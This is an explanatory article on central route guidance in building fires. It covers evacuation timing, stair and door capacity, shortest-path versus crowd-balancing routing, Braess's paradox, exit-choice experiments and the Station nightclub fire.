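# Central route guidance in building fires: when it helps evacuees and when it crowds them onto one path

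## How does a building empty, and what can route guidance change?

Route guidance is advice during an evacuation about which way to go. It can come from a sign, a loudspeaker, a staff member, a phone or a robot. The alternative is self-navigation, in which people choose their own way out from what they know, see and hear, helped only by ordinary fixed exit signs. *Emergency Management Systems and Algorithms* (Bi and Gelenbe, 2019) traces computer-aided guidance back to the 1970s, when it mostly gave emergency managers information to act on. Sensor networks inside buildings followed in the mid-1990s, and phones linked to remote servers followed around 2011.

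A central planner with information about the whole building could steer people away from the fire and long queues, but it could also send everybody down the same staircase. Researchers cannot test this with real fires in occupied buildings, so most evidence on survival comes from simulations. Trials with people mostly measure which exit they choose.

### From ignition to the exit

Much of the time in an evacuation passes before anyone starts walking. CFPA Europe's *Fire safety engineering concerning evacuation from buildings* (2023), a guideline from a federation of national fire protection bodies, divides the process into detection, alarm, pre-movement and travel. Detection lasts from ignition until a person or a device notices the fire. If the alarm then sounds throughout the building at once, the alarm stage adds no time. If staff receive a warning first and check it, the guideline allows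 two to five minutes. If somebody has to find and press a manual call point, it gives no reliable range.

People who hear an alarm rarely leave immediately. They carry on with what they were doing until they accept that the alarm is real, and then they investigate, shut down machines, look for their children, warn others or try to put the fire out. They also spend time working out which exit to use, and guidance might shorten that part of the delay. The delay is often longer than the walk that follows. Most people set off fairly close together, but a few leave much later. *A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations*, by Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues, gathers such delays for 13,591 evacuees in 16 countries. The data came from 103 drills and only 9 real fires, so engineers know much more about how long people take to start leaving in a drill than in a fire.

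Then people pick a route, walk, queue wherever the route narrows, and reach a place of safety outdoors or in a protected part of the building.

### Time available and time needed

Engineers judge an evacuation by comparing two times, both counted from ignition. The available safe egress time, ASET, ends when smoke, heat or toxic gas makes a particular space unusable. The required safe egress time, RSET, ends when everyone has reached safety:

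RSET = detection + alarm + pre-movement + travel

The safety margin is ASET minus RSET. Both figures are uncertain, so a design needs a margin comfortably above zero.

ASET varies between spaces in the same building. A corridor next to the fire may be lost in two minutes while a stair at the far end stays clear for half an hour, so changing route can change how much time a person has. One cautious method ends ASET when the layer of hot smoke under the ceiling comes down to 2.5 metres above the floor of the escape route. Other limits are based on visibility, and CFPA Europe's guideline lists 10 metres for large spaces and 5 metres for small ones. Smoke also slows people long before it overcomes them. The same guideline gives a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second in clear air and 0.3 in irritant smoke, and states that about 30% of people turn back when they can see no more than three metres.

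Engineers measure toxic exposure with the fractional effective dose (FED), a running total expressed as a fraction of the dose expected to incapacitate a person, meaning that they can no longer get out on their own. If the air in a corridor would incapacitate someone in ten minutes, each minute spent there adds 0.1. People differ in how much they can tolerate. In its account of high-rise fire experiments by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the North American firefighters' union (IAFF) says that about 11% of people are likely to be incapacitated at an FED of 0.3, half at 1.0 and about 89% at 3.0. Even if a plan keeps everyone just under 1.0, many of the old, the very young and the ill are still likely to be incapacitated.

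FED values also depend on what the modeller counts. The NIST calculation included carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and lack of oxygen, but left out cyanide and irritant gases, which could raise the total. It also assumed that the victim stayed in one place. For someone who is moving, the modeller has to add up the exposure along the route, minute by minute, as the fire grows. Two people who take the same corridor three minutes apart can receive very different doses, and so can two people who enter it together if one has to queue.

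### How many people a door or stair can pass

Density is the number of people per square metre. Flow is the number who pass a line each second, and specific flow is that number per metre of usable width. The capacity of a door, corridor or stair is the greatest number of people who can pass through it in a given time. A bottleneck is the part of a route with the lowest capacity, where queues form. Clearance time runs from the start of movement until the last person is out.

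People slow down as the space around them fills. CFPA Europe uses a straight-line rule for this, with speed S in metres per second and density D in people per square metre:

S = K × (1 − 0.266 × D)

K is 1.40 for corridors and doorways, and between 1.00 and 1.23 for stairs, depending on the shape of the steps. Specific flow is speed times density, so it rises at first, peaks, and then falls. For a corridor the rule gives these values:

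| Density (people per m²) | Speed (m/s) | Specific flow (people per second per metre) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.54 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1.9 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| 3.0 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

Below about 0.54 people per square metre, people can walk without obstructing one another. Flow through a corridor peaks at 1.9 people per square metre. At 3.0, the corridor holds about half as many people again, but about a third fewer get through in a given time. In *Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics*, Adrian, Amos and colleagues (2025) accept this general pattern but warn that the values vary with the mix of people, the culture, the building and the data collection method. The worst outcome of crowding is a crowd crush, which they define as a situation where people have no space between them, lose control of their movements and are injured or killed by the pressure.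 They argue that the popular word "stampede" wrongly blames the crowd for what is usually a failure of crowd management.

Stairs pass fewer people than corridors, at most 0.94 to 1.16 per second per metre of width. People also keep away from walls, so the guideline takes 150 millimetres off each side of a stair or doorway. A stair 1.2 metres wide then has 0.9 metres of usable width. Steps of a common size pass 1.01 people per second per metre, so this stair can carry about 0.91 people per second, or 55 a minute. NIST measured a mean speed of 0.44 metres per second for people going down stairs in building evacuations, about half of the 0.85 to 1.1 that CFPA Europe quotes for people with room to move. In places the mean fell to 0.10.

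Suppose 200 people on an office floor must use that one stair. A detector picks up the fire after 60 seconds and the alarm sounds at once. The quickest people set off 30 seconds later and reach the stair 30 seconds after that. From then on people queue, and at 0.91 people per second, all 200 take 220 seconds to pass through. RSET is 340 seconds, nearly two thirds of which is the time taken to pass through the stair.

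If the floor is nearly empty, however, nobody queues, and the evacuation time depends on when the last person leaves their desk and how long that person takes to walk out. CFPA Europe has engineers calculate the time for a full floor and a one-third-full floor, assuming in both cases that the largest exit is out of use, and design for the longer result, which is usually that of the full floor. Advice that spreads people between exits can save time only where there would have been a queue. In a sparsely occupied building, route advice can help mainly by keeping people out of the smoke.

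Flow is harder to calculate when several floors empty into one stair. As a rule of thumb, when two floors leave together, each empties at about half the rate it would alone. In some crowded stairwells, however, people on the lower floor wait until those coming from above have passed. CFPA Europe recommends computer simulation for such cases.

### The building as a graph

A computer that plans routes needs a simpler picture of the building than an architect's drawing. The usual one is a graph: a set of places (rooms, corridor junctions, stair doors) joined by links, each with a number attached. Here is a very small floor, with distances in metres:

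```
West stair ---25--- Point A ---20--- Point B ---12--- East stair
                       \               /
                        10           15
                          \         /
                            Office
```

Dijkstra's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1956, finds the shortest path through such a graph. It keeps a list of the shortest distance found so far to each place, and at each step it settles the nearest place that is still open. From the office, point A is 10 metres away and point B is 15. The algorithm settles A first and checks the routes onward from it. Through A, the west stair is 35 metres from the office and B is 30, which is longer than the 15 already on the list. The algorithm settles B next and finds the east stair at 27 metres. The east stair is now the nearest open place, so the search can stop. The shortest route goes through B, even though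 A is closer to the office. The method works because a settled place can never turn out to be nearer, as long as no link has a negative length.

The numbers on the links can be metres, seconds or a penalty for danger. Bi and Gelenbe describe an early system for underground mines that weighted each link by its distance from the hazard and its supply of fresh air, then ran Dijkstra's algorithm to find the safest path. If smoke reaches the link between B and the east stair, and the planner raises that link's value from 12 to 40, the route east totals 55 and people in the office should go west. A planner can also run the search backwards from the exits. This gives the best next step from every place in the building in one pass, which is the information needed to set the signs.

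In this form, the graph does not include people. The calculation does not count how many evacuees have already been given the same route, so a planner can send everyone on the floor that way and fill one stair.

### Where, what and how

Three design decisions are easy to confuse: where the routes are computed, what the computation minimises, and how the advice reaches people.

In centralised guidance, one planner with a view of the whole building works out the routes. In decentralised guidance, many points, such as signs, sensors or phones, do so with partial information. Either kind may or may not account for crowding. In their survey, Bi and Gelenbe describe two centralised systems in which evacuees' phones send data to a remote server, which computes the routes. In one, the server picks each person's shortest safe route from the distance to the exit and the temperatures along the way.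 This is shortest-path guidance, which ignores how many people it sends the same way. In the other, the server looks for the quickest route with congestion included, which is congestion-aware guidance. Decentralised systems can also ignore crowding. In one sensor network from the survey, each sensor holds an "altitude" that increases with its distance from the nearest exit, sensors near the hazard raise theirs, and the escape route leads from higher to lower altitudes. This network has no central computer and does not count people.

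A route planner can minimise distance, travel time, toxic exposure or clearance time. *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations*, by Fang, Tam and colleagues, minimises exposure, measured as fractional effective dose (FED), and its planner will accept a longer walk through cleaner air. Unlike the other three, clearance time is a property of the whole crowd. Minimising it may mean giving some people a longer route than they would have chosen, so that the last person gets out sooner.

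The way guidance is delivered limits how precisely a planner can direct people. A dynamic exit sign, whose direction or message can change during an emergency, shows the same arrow to everyone in front of it. With phones, a planner can direct two people at neighbouring desks to different stairs. Loudspeakers can be used to direct a floor or a zone, but hardly an individual.

### What guidance could add, and what it cannot

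Route guidance can help because people in a building usually cannot see the fire or tell where it will spread in the next few minutes. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires*, from June 2026, gives the example of an office worker with a little smoke in the hallway between them and the nearest exit. A shortest-path planner would send the worker through the smoke, but if the fire grows quickly, that exit may be deadly by the time they reach it. A planner that forecasts the fire would send them to the far end of the hallway instead. *Algorithmic Evaluation of Fire Evacuation Efficiency Under Dynamic Crowd and Smoke Conditions*, a January 2026 study of deep underground stations, compared two shortest-path methods, Dijkstra's algorithm and A\*. When congestion and smoke changed during the run, the longest evacuation times varied irregularly between the two, which suggests that guidance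 based only on current conditions can lead to bad routes.

People can also learn from guidance about exits they do not know and queues they cannot see. Adrian and colleagues note that people often leave by a familiar exit even when an emergency exit is closer. Someone who sees a queue only on reaching it has already lost the time it took to get there.

Theory gives some idea of how much it helps to know the building and where its occupants are. *A framework for distributed discrete evacuation strategies* (2025) compares a central planner, who can solve the problem efficiently as a flow through a network, with agents who know the map and the exits but not how many others there are or where they started. If the agents also lack a map, the problem includes older search and exploration problems for which, in general, no strategy can guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the best possible.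 These results concern idealised agents on graphs. A hotel visitor at least has exit signs, but is still closer to the agent without a map than to the central planner.

Route guidance cannot increase the capacity of a staircase. If 400 people share two stairs like the one described above, which together pass about 1.8 people per second, they need at least 220 seconds to pass through. Guidance can bring the actual time closer to that minimum by keeping both stairs in use. Planners can also stagger arrivals. For large, crowded multi-storey buildings, CFPA Europe advises sounding the alarm on the affected floor first and then on the floor above, so that not everyone reaches the exits at once. Holding people back shortens the queue on the stairs, but those who wait need a floor that stays free of smoke until they leave.

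## Why can the shortest path for each person be slow for the crowd?

Shortest-path advice is right for the first few people who follow it. For those behind them, escape time depends less on distance than on how many people reach the narrowest point ahead of them.

### The bottleneck formula

If n people take the same route, the last of them gets out after

T(n) = T(1) + (n − 1)t

T(1) is the time one person needs to travel the route alone, and t is the time the bottleneck needs per person. *A Modelling Approach To Human Navigation in Constrained Spaces* (Desmet, 2014), a doctoral thesis on evacuation routing, takes the formula from earlier work by Chen and Hung. When few people use a route, most of the total is walking time, so a shorter route is better. When many people use it, they spend most of the total waiting at the bottleneck, and a shorter walk hardly helps.

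Suppose 200 people set off at the same time from the same floor. Stair A is 30 seconds away, stair B is 60 seconds away, and each lets through one person a second. A person counts as out after passing through a stair. A is the shortest path for everyone, but if they all take it, the last person gets out after 30 + 199 = 229 seconds, and stair B stays empty. If 115 people take A and 85 take B, the last person on A gets out after 30 + 114 = 144 seconds, and the last on B after 60 + 84 = 144. Splitting the crowd this way makes 85 people walk twice as far, but the floor empties almost a minute and a half sooner.

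| Seconds after setting off | People out, all on A | People out, split 115/85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 31 | 32 |
| 100 | 71 | 112 |
| 144 | 115 | 200 |
| 150 | 121 | 200 |
| 229 | 200 | 200 |

If smoke closes both stairs at 150 seconds, the first plan leaves 79 people inside and the second leaves nobody.

With 31 people or fewer, no plan beats sending everyone to A, because the 31st person gets through A at 60 seconds, the earliest that anyone could get through B. With 32 or more, the last person gets through sooner if some people take the longer walk to B. In general, a second stair of the same width helps once the headcount exceeds 1 + (difference in walking time ÷ t), so shortest-path advice that is ideal on a quiet evening can be dangerous on a full working day.

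In *Capacity Based Evacuation with Dynamic Exit Signs*, Desmet and Gelenbe (2014) simulated the three lower floors of an engineering department at Imperial College London and found the same pattern. Everyone started on the first floor, where both staircases were about equally easy to reach, but shortest-path routes still overloaded the central staircase and left the eastern one nearly empty. They used the formula to calculate the minimum time needed to clear the floor using both staircases, and a planner that spread people between them came close to that time.

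The formula is better at giving such lower limits than at predicting how long a real evacuation will take. It assumes that people arrive at a steady rate, that they pass through the bottleneck at a steady rate however dense the crowd is, and that nobody else joins the route along the way. The last assumption fails for a stair that serves several floors, although Desmet argues that the lowest flight then limits the overall flow, and that applying the formula to that flight alone often gives a fair estimate.

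### Exits in use should finish together

The 115/85 split follows from an argument that R. L. Francis published in the early 1980s. If one route takes longer to clear than the others, a planner can move some of its people to another route so that the last person gets out sooner. The planner can repeat this until all the routes in use clear at the same moment, when any further move would make the last person get out later. Francis's uniformity principle therefore states that the exits in use should finish together to give the shortest clearance time. An exit should stay empty if it is so far away that even one person would reach it after everyone else had left.

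In the example, the walk to B is 30 seconds longer and each stair passes one person a second, so the best split sends 30 more people to A than to B. If B were narrower and passed only one person every two seconds, the best split would be 143 people to A and 57 to B, and both stairs would clear after 172 seconds.

A popular rule of thumb is to divide people among the exits in proportion to each exit's capacity. It works when the walks are about equally long, or so short compared with the queues that they hardly matter. In this example, it would send 100 people to each stair. Stair A would clear after 129 seconds and stair B after 159, so if smoke closed the stairs at 150 seconds, nine people would still be inside. According to Desmet, the rule also assumes that everyone can reach every exit about equally easily and that the routes do not cross, merge or split. Neither assumption is likely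 to hold throughout a large building.

Architects lay out exits on the assumption that people will use the nearest one. According to Desmet, they work out which part of the building each exit will serve, count the seats or workplaces there, and adjust the exits until capacity matches the count. Telling people to use the nearest exit therefore splits the crowd well when the building is full, or when it is half empty and people are evenly spread. People in a half-empty building are usually not evenly spread, however. The Melbourne Cricket Ground holds 100,000, but average attendance over the 2013 football season was about half of that, and only the final filled the stadium. Spectators at a half-empty match gather in the best seats, so the exits near those seats take longest to clear.

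Jarvis and Ratliff proved that, in their model, a single plan can give the shortest clearance time, the lowest average time and the largest number of people out at every moment. Minimising clearance time therefore need not make the average worse. In the two-stair example, the split cuts the average from about 130 seconds to 93, and the table shows that the number of people out is never lower than it would be without the split. In a case this simple, the planner does not need to know when the smoke will arrive.

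### Would well-informed people find the same split?

Antonsen's undergraduate honours thesis, *Selfish Routing on Dynamic Flows* (2015), asks how much worse an evacuation goes when everyone picks their own way out of a building than when a fire marshal directs them. Game theorists approach such questions by comparing two states. In a user equilibrium, also called a Nash equilibrium, nobody could get out sooner by changing only their own route. A system optimum is the best possible result for the crowd as a whole, which here means the shortest clearance time. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) argues that perfectly rational drivers with perfect information could be expected to reach the user equilibrium.

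In the two-stair example, the two states coincide. Suppose the 200 people choose in order of their place in the crowd, each taking the faster stair for themselves and knowing what those ahead have chosen. The first 30 pick A, because even the last of them gets out after 59 seconds and B takes at least 60. The 31st can get out after 60 seconds either way. After that, the two stairs fill evenly, ending with 115 people on A and 85 on B, which is also the best split for the crowd as a whole.

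This depends on everyone setting off at once. Suppose instead that the same 200 people come down a wide staircase into a lobby, two every second for 100 seconds. As before, exit A is 30 seconds away, exit B is 60 seconds away, and each lets through one person a second. The first arrivals see no queue at A and go there. Two people a second join and one a second leaves, so the wait at A grows by a second every second. For the first 30 seconds A is still quicker, and nobody uses B. After that, the wait at A equals the extra 30 seconds it takes to walk to B, and each later pair splits between the exits. The last two people get out after 159 seconds.

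A planner could get everyone out in 144 seconds by sending one person from each of the first 85 pairs to exit B and everybody else to exit A. People would then start using exit B 30 seconds earlier. If smoke closed both exits at 150 seconds, everyone would already be out under the plan, but 18 people would still be inside if each person had chosen an exit in their own interest.

Everyone in the lobby knew the queues and chose sensibly, but the people who took the early places at A caused a delay that fell only on those behind them. Economists call such an effect an externality, and *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook on road traffic, uses the same idea to explain why drivers' own choices can produce avoidable congestion. The plan that remedies this makes 29 people leave later than if they had chosen for themselves, by up to 29 seconds. They would have to walk past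 an exit that they could see was free.

The loss in the lobby is about 10%. Schmand, Schürenberg and Strehler (2025), in *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO*, studied how large the loss can get in layouts of this type, where people pass through several stages in turn and choose between parallel links at each. If queues are first-come, first-served and everyone always takes the quickest way to the next stage, the last person needs at most twice the optimal time. The paper also gives cases in which the last person's time approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the optimum.

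### When an extra passage makes things worse

In the lobby, people used the second exit too late but were still better off for having it. In other layouts, locking one of the doors would leave a well-informed crowd better off. This is Braess's paradox, which the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described for road networks in 1968. Adding a link can lead people to choose routes that leave everyone, or the last of them, worse off.

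A version of a network that Antonsen uses shows how this happens with queues. Two routes lead out of a room, one through junction U and one through junction V, and a one-way passage runs from U to V. The numbers are walking times in steps of, say, ten seconds:

```
Room ---1--- U ---2--- Outside
Room ---2--- V ---1--- Outside
             U ---1--> V   (passage)
```

Only one person can start along each link in each step. Each of the three possible routes takes three steps when clear. Four people leave in order, and if two reach a link together, the one earlier in that order goes first.

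| Person | Route, passage open | Out after | Route, passage shut | Out after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | U | 3 steps | U | 3 steps |
| Second | V | 3 steps | V | 3 steps |
| Third | U, passage, V | 4 steps | U | 4 steps |
| Fourth | U or V | 5 steps | V | 4 steps |

The third person can get out after four steps by any of the routes, so taking the passage doesn't delay them. But it uses a place on the first part of one route and the last part of the other, so the fourth person meets a queue on both. With the passage shut, the third person can delay only one side, and the last person gets out a step sooner.

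Chen, Deng and Wang proved in *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity* (September 2026) exactly which layouts can never produce this paradox. They are layouts where people choose a route only at the start, though routes may merge later, and layouts made of several such pieces placed end to end. The two stairs and the lobby both qualify. Every other layout, including a building with a cross-corridor where people can switch stairs halfway, can produce the paradox for some combination of lengths and capacities. The proof assumes a steady inflow from a single starting point and concerns the longest time anyone spends on the way.

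A planner cannot rule out the paradox from the floor plan alone, though this does not mean it is common in buildings. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) reports that Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that the paradox is likely to occur in large random networks. Widening an existing link can also increase travel time. *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time* (Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, again for a steady stream of people. It also shows that once the queues settle, travel time changes only when capacity crosses certain thresholds, so a slightly wider door may make no difference.

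### How large is the gap?

For layouts in general, an earlier analysis limited the loss from self-interested choice to the same factor of 1.58 if, as conjectured, sending the same number of people into a network faster never delays the last arrival. In November 2026, Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch reported in *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls* that José Correa had found a counterexample, so that analysis no longer guarantees the limit. Limits on the time of the last arrival still hold for certain simple layouts, and for general ones if the planner may change some of the capacities.

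In a fire, the number of people who are out by a given moment may matter more, and Graf and colleagues note that there is no limit to how badly self-interested choice can do on this measure. *A Scalable Game-theoretic Approach to Urban Evacuation Routing and Scheduling* (2024) gives road networks in which the total evacuation time grows to many times the optimum as the network gets larger. But these are worst cases that mathematicians constructed, and we can infer little from them about an ordinary office block.

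It is unclear how large the gap is for real crowds on foot. Kretz, Lehmann and Hofsäß (2014), in *User Equilibrium Route Assignment for Microscopic Pedestrian Simulation*, suspect that it is usually small because the two states often differ little on realistic road networks, but they give no measurements for pedestrians. They also ask whether it is acceptable to send a few people along a worse route to benefit many others, and suggest that the user equilibrium is a good enough target for evacuation planning.

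Their other point seems more important for guidance. Commuters come close to a user equilibrium because they make the same journey every day, while people in a real emergency are usually evacuating that building for the first time. Kretz and colleagues therefore expect evacuees to do worse than the equilibrium, and suggest that better signs could bring them closer to it. In the lobby, the last person would leave after 229 seconds if everyone took the nearest exit. Good information alone would cut that to 159 seconds, and saving a further 15 would require some people to act against their own interest. Observation is needed to find out which exits people actually choose without such information.

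### What crowding does besides causing delay

In all these examples, t stays the same however many people are waiting, but in a real crowd it can rise. Under the speed rule that CFPA Europe uses, a corridor with three people per square metre passes about a third fewer people than it does at the best density. If crowding slowed stair A by the same proportion, sending all 200 people there would take 339 seconds instead of 229. Shortest-path advice would then make the queue both longer and slower.

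When people press towards a door from several sides, they can also block it by wedging against one another in an arch. Bi and Gelenbe describe a simulation of a room in which such arches formed at overused exits. Where a door was wide enough for more than one person at a time, people came through in bursts of varying size.

Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek proposed the "faster is slower" effect in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (2000). In their model, each person accelerates towards a desired speed and keeps some distance from others. When people touch, they push against each other and friction slows them. The room empties sooner as the desired speed rises to about 1.5 metres per second. Above that speed, pressure at the door increases, arches of jammed people block it more often and for longer, and the room takes longer to empty.

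Experiments with volunteers have produced conflicting results on whether hurrying slows a crowd. Garcimartín and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Evidence of the "Faster Is Slower" Effect*, found that a group took longer to get through a narrow door when its members were allowed to push. Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini (2019), in *When "Push" Does Not Come to "Shove"*, found that greater urgency shortened the evacuation. The effect probably depends on the width of the door and on how hard people push, and experimenters cannot responsibly let volunteers push as hard as people might in a fire. It seems safest to treat the effect as a real risk at narrow doors under heavy pressure, not as a general law that hurrying slows evacuation.

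If crowding does reduce the flow through a door, keeping people back from it can help. *Qualitative behaviour and numerical approximation of solutions to conservation laws* (2015) tests this in a mathematical model of a corridor whose exit works less well as the crowd in front of it gets denser. Placing an obstacle before the exit cut the evacuation time from 29.5 to 24.2 in the model's units. The paper calls this a Braess paradox for pedestrians, although no one in the model chooses a route and the gain comes from keeping the density at the exit down. The obstacle helped only in a narrow band of positions, about a twentieth of the range tested, so the result hardly supports putting columns in front of fire exits.

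Crowds are most dangerous at densities well above those at which flow peaks. According to the engineer John Fruin, a crowd behaves almost like a fluid at around seven people per square metre. People are pressed together on all sides, and a push at one point travels through the crowd as a wave that can lift people off their feet. Many small pushes add up to a force that nobody can resist. Victims usually die because the pressure stops them from expanding their chests to breathe, which can happen while they are still standing. If someone falls, those behind may fall on top of them because they cannot stop or step around.

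A crush can form without anyone behaving wildly, because people at the back of a crowd cannot see that those at the front have stopped and keep moving into what looks like free space. This is one reason crowd researchers avoid the word "stampede", which suggests a running herd, when people in a crush can barely move. They also object to "panic" because it suggests blind, selfish flight, whereas studies of disasters have mostly found people acting sensibly on the little they knew, and often helping strangers. The wording matters in practice because managers who expect panic may delay the alarm or withhold information, which leaves people less time to get out. If they see a crush as a problem of density instead, they will try to limit how many people arrive at a door or stair at once.

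## Where do people go when nobody directs them?

Guidance can help much more when people head for the nearest exit than when they know how long the queues are and choose sensibly, so its value depends partly on which is closer to how real crowds behave. Researchers have studied this with computer games, staged evacuations and virtual reality, where they can repeat a situation many times but cannot put anyone in danger. Investigators of real fires must reconstruct a single event from video, survivors' accounts and the places where people died.

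### Queues in plain view

*Information use by humans during dynamic route choice in virtual crowd evacuations* (Bode, Kemloh Wagoum and Codling, 2015) describes an experiment in which 464 volunteers used mouse clicks to steer one figure through a room shown from above on a screen. Two doors led into corridors of unequal length, which met at the exit. A simulated crowd split about evenly between the doors. In the basic version, the volunteers could see no difference between the two routes, and 29 out of 58 took the shorter one, as expected by chance.

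The researchers then made three changes, separately and in combination. They showed the whole layout, so that volunteers could see which corridor was shorter. They made the door to the longer corridor one and a half times as wide, so that its queue cleared faster. They also displayed a message about an accident, telling volunteers to leave and try to beat the fastest time so far.

Showing the shorter route made no measurable difference, while widening the other door drew people to it. They could have been responding to the door itself or to the queue in front of it. To find out which, Bode and colleagues tracked each volunteer's choice over time, with about 20 readings per person, and compared 16 statistical models that used different selections from four pieces of information: door width, route length, queue length and queue speed. Without the accident message, the models with both queue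 measures explained the choices best, and adding door width did not improve them, so people had apparently been watching the queue.

But only 47 of the 464 switched doors after setting off, and the accident message made switching rarer still, though its effect was only just statistically significant. People were less likely to switch the closer they came to a door, and those stuck in a queue with others blocking their way almost always stayed there. The message was a line of text with no reward attached, so it put people under far less pressure than a fire would. If pressure has the same effect in a fire, people will choose a door by what they see in the first few seconds and mostly keep to it, even if their queue stops moving.

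Because the volunteers saw the building from above, the game can show which information people use when they have all of it, but not what they would notice from inside a crowd. The simulated crowd also set off instantly, so both queues had formed before the volunteers had to choose. Half the volunteers were 23 or younger. Bode and colleagues suspect that some volunteers never understood which corridor was shorter, so the experiment is weak evidence that distance does not matter.

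Distance did matter when people had to cover it on foot. *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized to Learn Humans’ Navigational Escape* (Haghani, Sarvi and colleagues, 2016) compared the exits people chose from pictures with those they chose while running. Interviewers stopped 169 people as they left a building in Melbourne and showed each of them 14 pictures of its floor plan, marked with four exits, the other people and the respondent's imagined position. The year after the interviews, up to 150 paid volunteers at a time escaped from a simplified model of the same floor, in 20 runs with two to four exits. A large obstacle hid some of the exits, and the experimenters told the volunteers to compete as if they were running from a serious threat. Eleven people then spent nearly 500 hours finding the moment in the video when each runner settled on an exit. This produced 3,015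 choices, compared with 2,338 from the pictures.

Haghani and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to both sets of choices. It gives each exit a score V, based on its distance d in metres, the number of people q crowding around it and the number f on their way to it. For the staged runs, the simplest version is:

V = −0.256d − 0.138q − 0.024f + 0.710, if the exit is in view

V = −0.256d − 0.138q + 0.093f, if it is hidden

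The probability that someone picks a given exit is e^V for that exit divided by the sum of e^V over all the exits. Suppose two exits are in view, one 10 metres away and the other 20. If nobody is waiting at either, the model predicts that 93% of people take the nearer one. That share falls to 76% when ten people are waiting at the nearer exit, and to 45% when twenty are.

So people do respond to queues, but perhaps not strongly enough. If a door lets through one person a second and people walk at 1.2 metres per second, the farther exit is quicker once nine people are waiting at the nearer one. In the model, most people switch only when 19 are waiting. This comparison is rough, because the gap depends on door width and how fast people run, and some of the trial doors were wide.

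People were less willing to go farther to avoid a queue in the staged runs than their choices from pictures suggested. Dividing the weight for a queue by the weight for distance gives the extra distance they would accept to have one person fewer in front of them. This was about two metres in the picture survey but only about half a metre in the runs. Haghani and colleagues suggest that distance seems less important to people who don't have to cover it. Choices in the runs were also more random, probably because runners had less time and a poorer view. Even so, the probabilities that the two models predicted for an exit differed by only about ten percentage points on average. Cheap surveys can therefore show what attracts people and what puts them off, but they measure the strength of these effects less reliably.

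The runners were trying to win, the air was clear, and they knew there would be exits on both sides of the obstacle. Haghani and colleagues warn that people in acute fear may pay attention to fewer things, and that smoke could change how much weight people give to each.

### Following other people

In the two formulas, people already heading for an exit make the next person less likely to choose it if it is in view and more likely if it is hidden. Ten people running towards a visible exit lower the odds that the next person picks it by about a fifth, while ten people running round a corner towards a hidden exit multiply the odds by about 2.5. People heading for a visible door are likely to form a queue there, but when the door is hidden, their movement is a sign that there is a way out. A crowd heading for a hidden exit can therefore keep growing, because nobody at the back can see how long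 the queue is.

This may help to explain why virtual-reality experiments on following the crowd seem to disagree. Li and Liu (2025), in *Analysis of pedestrian wayfinding under herd effect in VR fire evacuation*, put 162 volunteers aged 19 to 30 into a virtual library fire with two escape routes of about equal length, each with exit signs and some smoke. Before each volunteer reached the fork, 100 simulated people had chosen a route. When all 100 had gone the same way, 69% to 73% of volunteers followed them, depending on whether the crowd had gone left or right. When the crowd had split 70 to 30, 59% to 64% went with the majority. About half would have gone that way by chance, so even a unanimous crowd swayed only about one person in five.

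Volunteers also followed a mostly male crowd more often than a mostly female one (79% compared with 64% when everybody in the crowd had gone the same way). Li and Liu attribute this to common beliefs about who copes better in a crisis, which may differ elsewhere. Each volunteer went through 16 versions of the scene, but the main statistical tests treated these as 16 independent choices, so the results are less certain than they look.

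Teng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the influence of context effects on crowd exit selection*, found more avoidance. Their 131 volunteers saw a virtual fire with one exit 20 metres away and another 30 metres away. Either 10 or 25 simulated people stood near the closer exit in some versions, and the researchers chose those numbers after asking people what they would call crowded. Volunteers tended to avoid the crowded exit, and they followed others much less often when the scene included a crowd. This crowd stood in plain view at the door, whereas the one in the library was already moving along a route it had picked, so following it probably did not look slow.

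Virtual reality lets researchers isolate a single cue by keeping everything else the same. But it can't show how people would weigh a queue against smoke that might kill them, and the sixteenth alarm of the session no longer surprises anyone. None of these experiments measured how strongly people prefer the door they came in by, a preference that was probably decisive in one of the best-documented fires.

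### The Station nightclub

On 20 February 2003, a band's fireworks set light to foam on the walls around the stage of The Station, a single-storey nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, and a hundred people died. The official *Report of the Technical Investigation of The Station Nightclub Fire* (Grosshandler, Bryner and colleagues, 2005) times parts of the evacuation to within a few seconds, using footage from a television cameraman who was filming inside. According to the report, the first customers recognised the danger 24 seconds after the foam caught fire, most of the crowd began to move at about 30 seconds, and the alarm sounded at 41 seconds. After about 90 seconds, conditions around the dance floor would have incapacitated or killed anyone still standing there.

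The club had a main entrance at the front, a side door by the bar, a door beside the stage and another in the kitchen, which customers were unlikely to find. Between 56% and 66% of the occupants appear to have headed for the main entrance. Its double doors looked wide from outside, but to reach them everyone had to pass through a single interior door, where streams of people merged. In the video, the flow of people stops after 71 seconds. The camera then turned away, and when it turned back half a minute later, people lay piled up in the doorway and hardly anyone could get out.

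Newspaper interviews established how 248 of the roughly 350 survivors left:

| Way out | Survivors |
| --- | --- |
| Main entrance | 91 |
| Windows | 79 |
| Side door by the bar | 46 |
| Door beside the stage | 20 |
| Kitchen door | 12 |

Many survivors said they had not known of any door except the main one. A regular customer who left by the side door with her friends said they managed it "only because we know where the door is". One man said a club employee had tried to keep him from using the stage door because it was for the band. Fire probably blocked that door within 85 seconds. The staff apparently never told people to leave, and some customers thought the flames were part of the show or did not want to lose their place in the crowd.

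The share of people who headed for the main entrance is an estimate. For the lower figure, Grosshandler and colleagues added the 91 people who got out that way to 58 who died in the entryway, just inside it or in the adjoining sunroom. The higher figure also includes people who turned to the windows after the entrance jammed. Nobody knows where every victim first tried to go, and about a hundred survivors are missing from the count. Lawsuits and criminal proceedings also limited the investigators' access to witnesses. However, the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that most people headed for one door.

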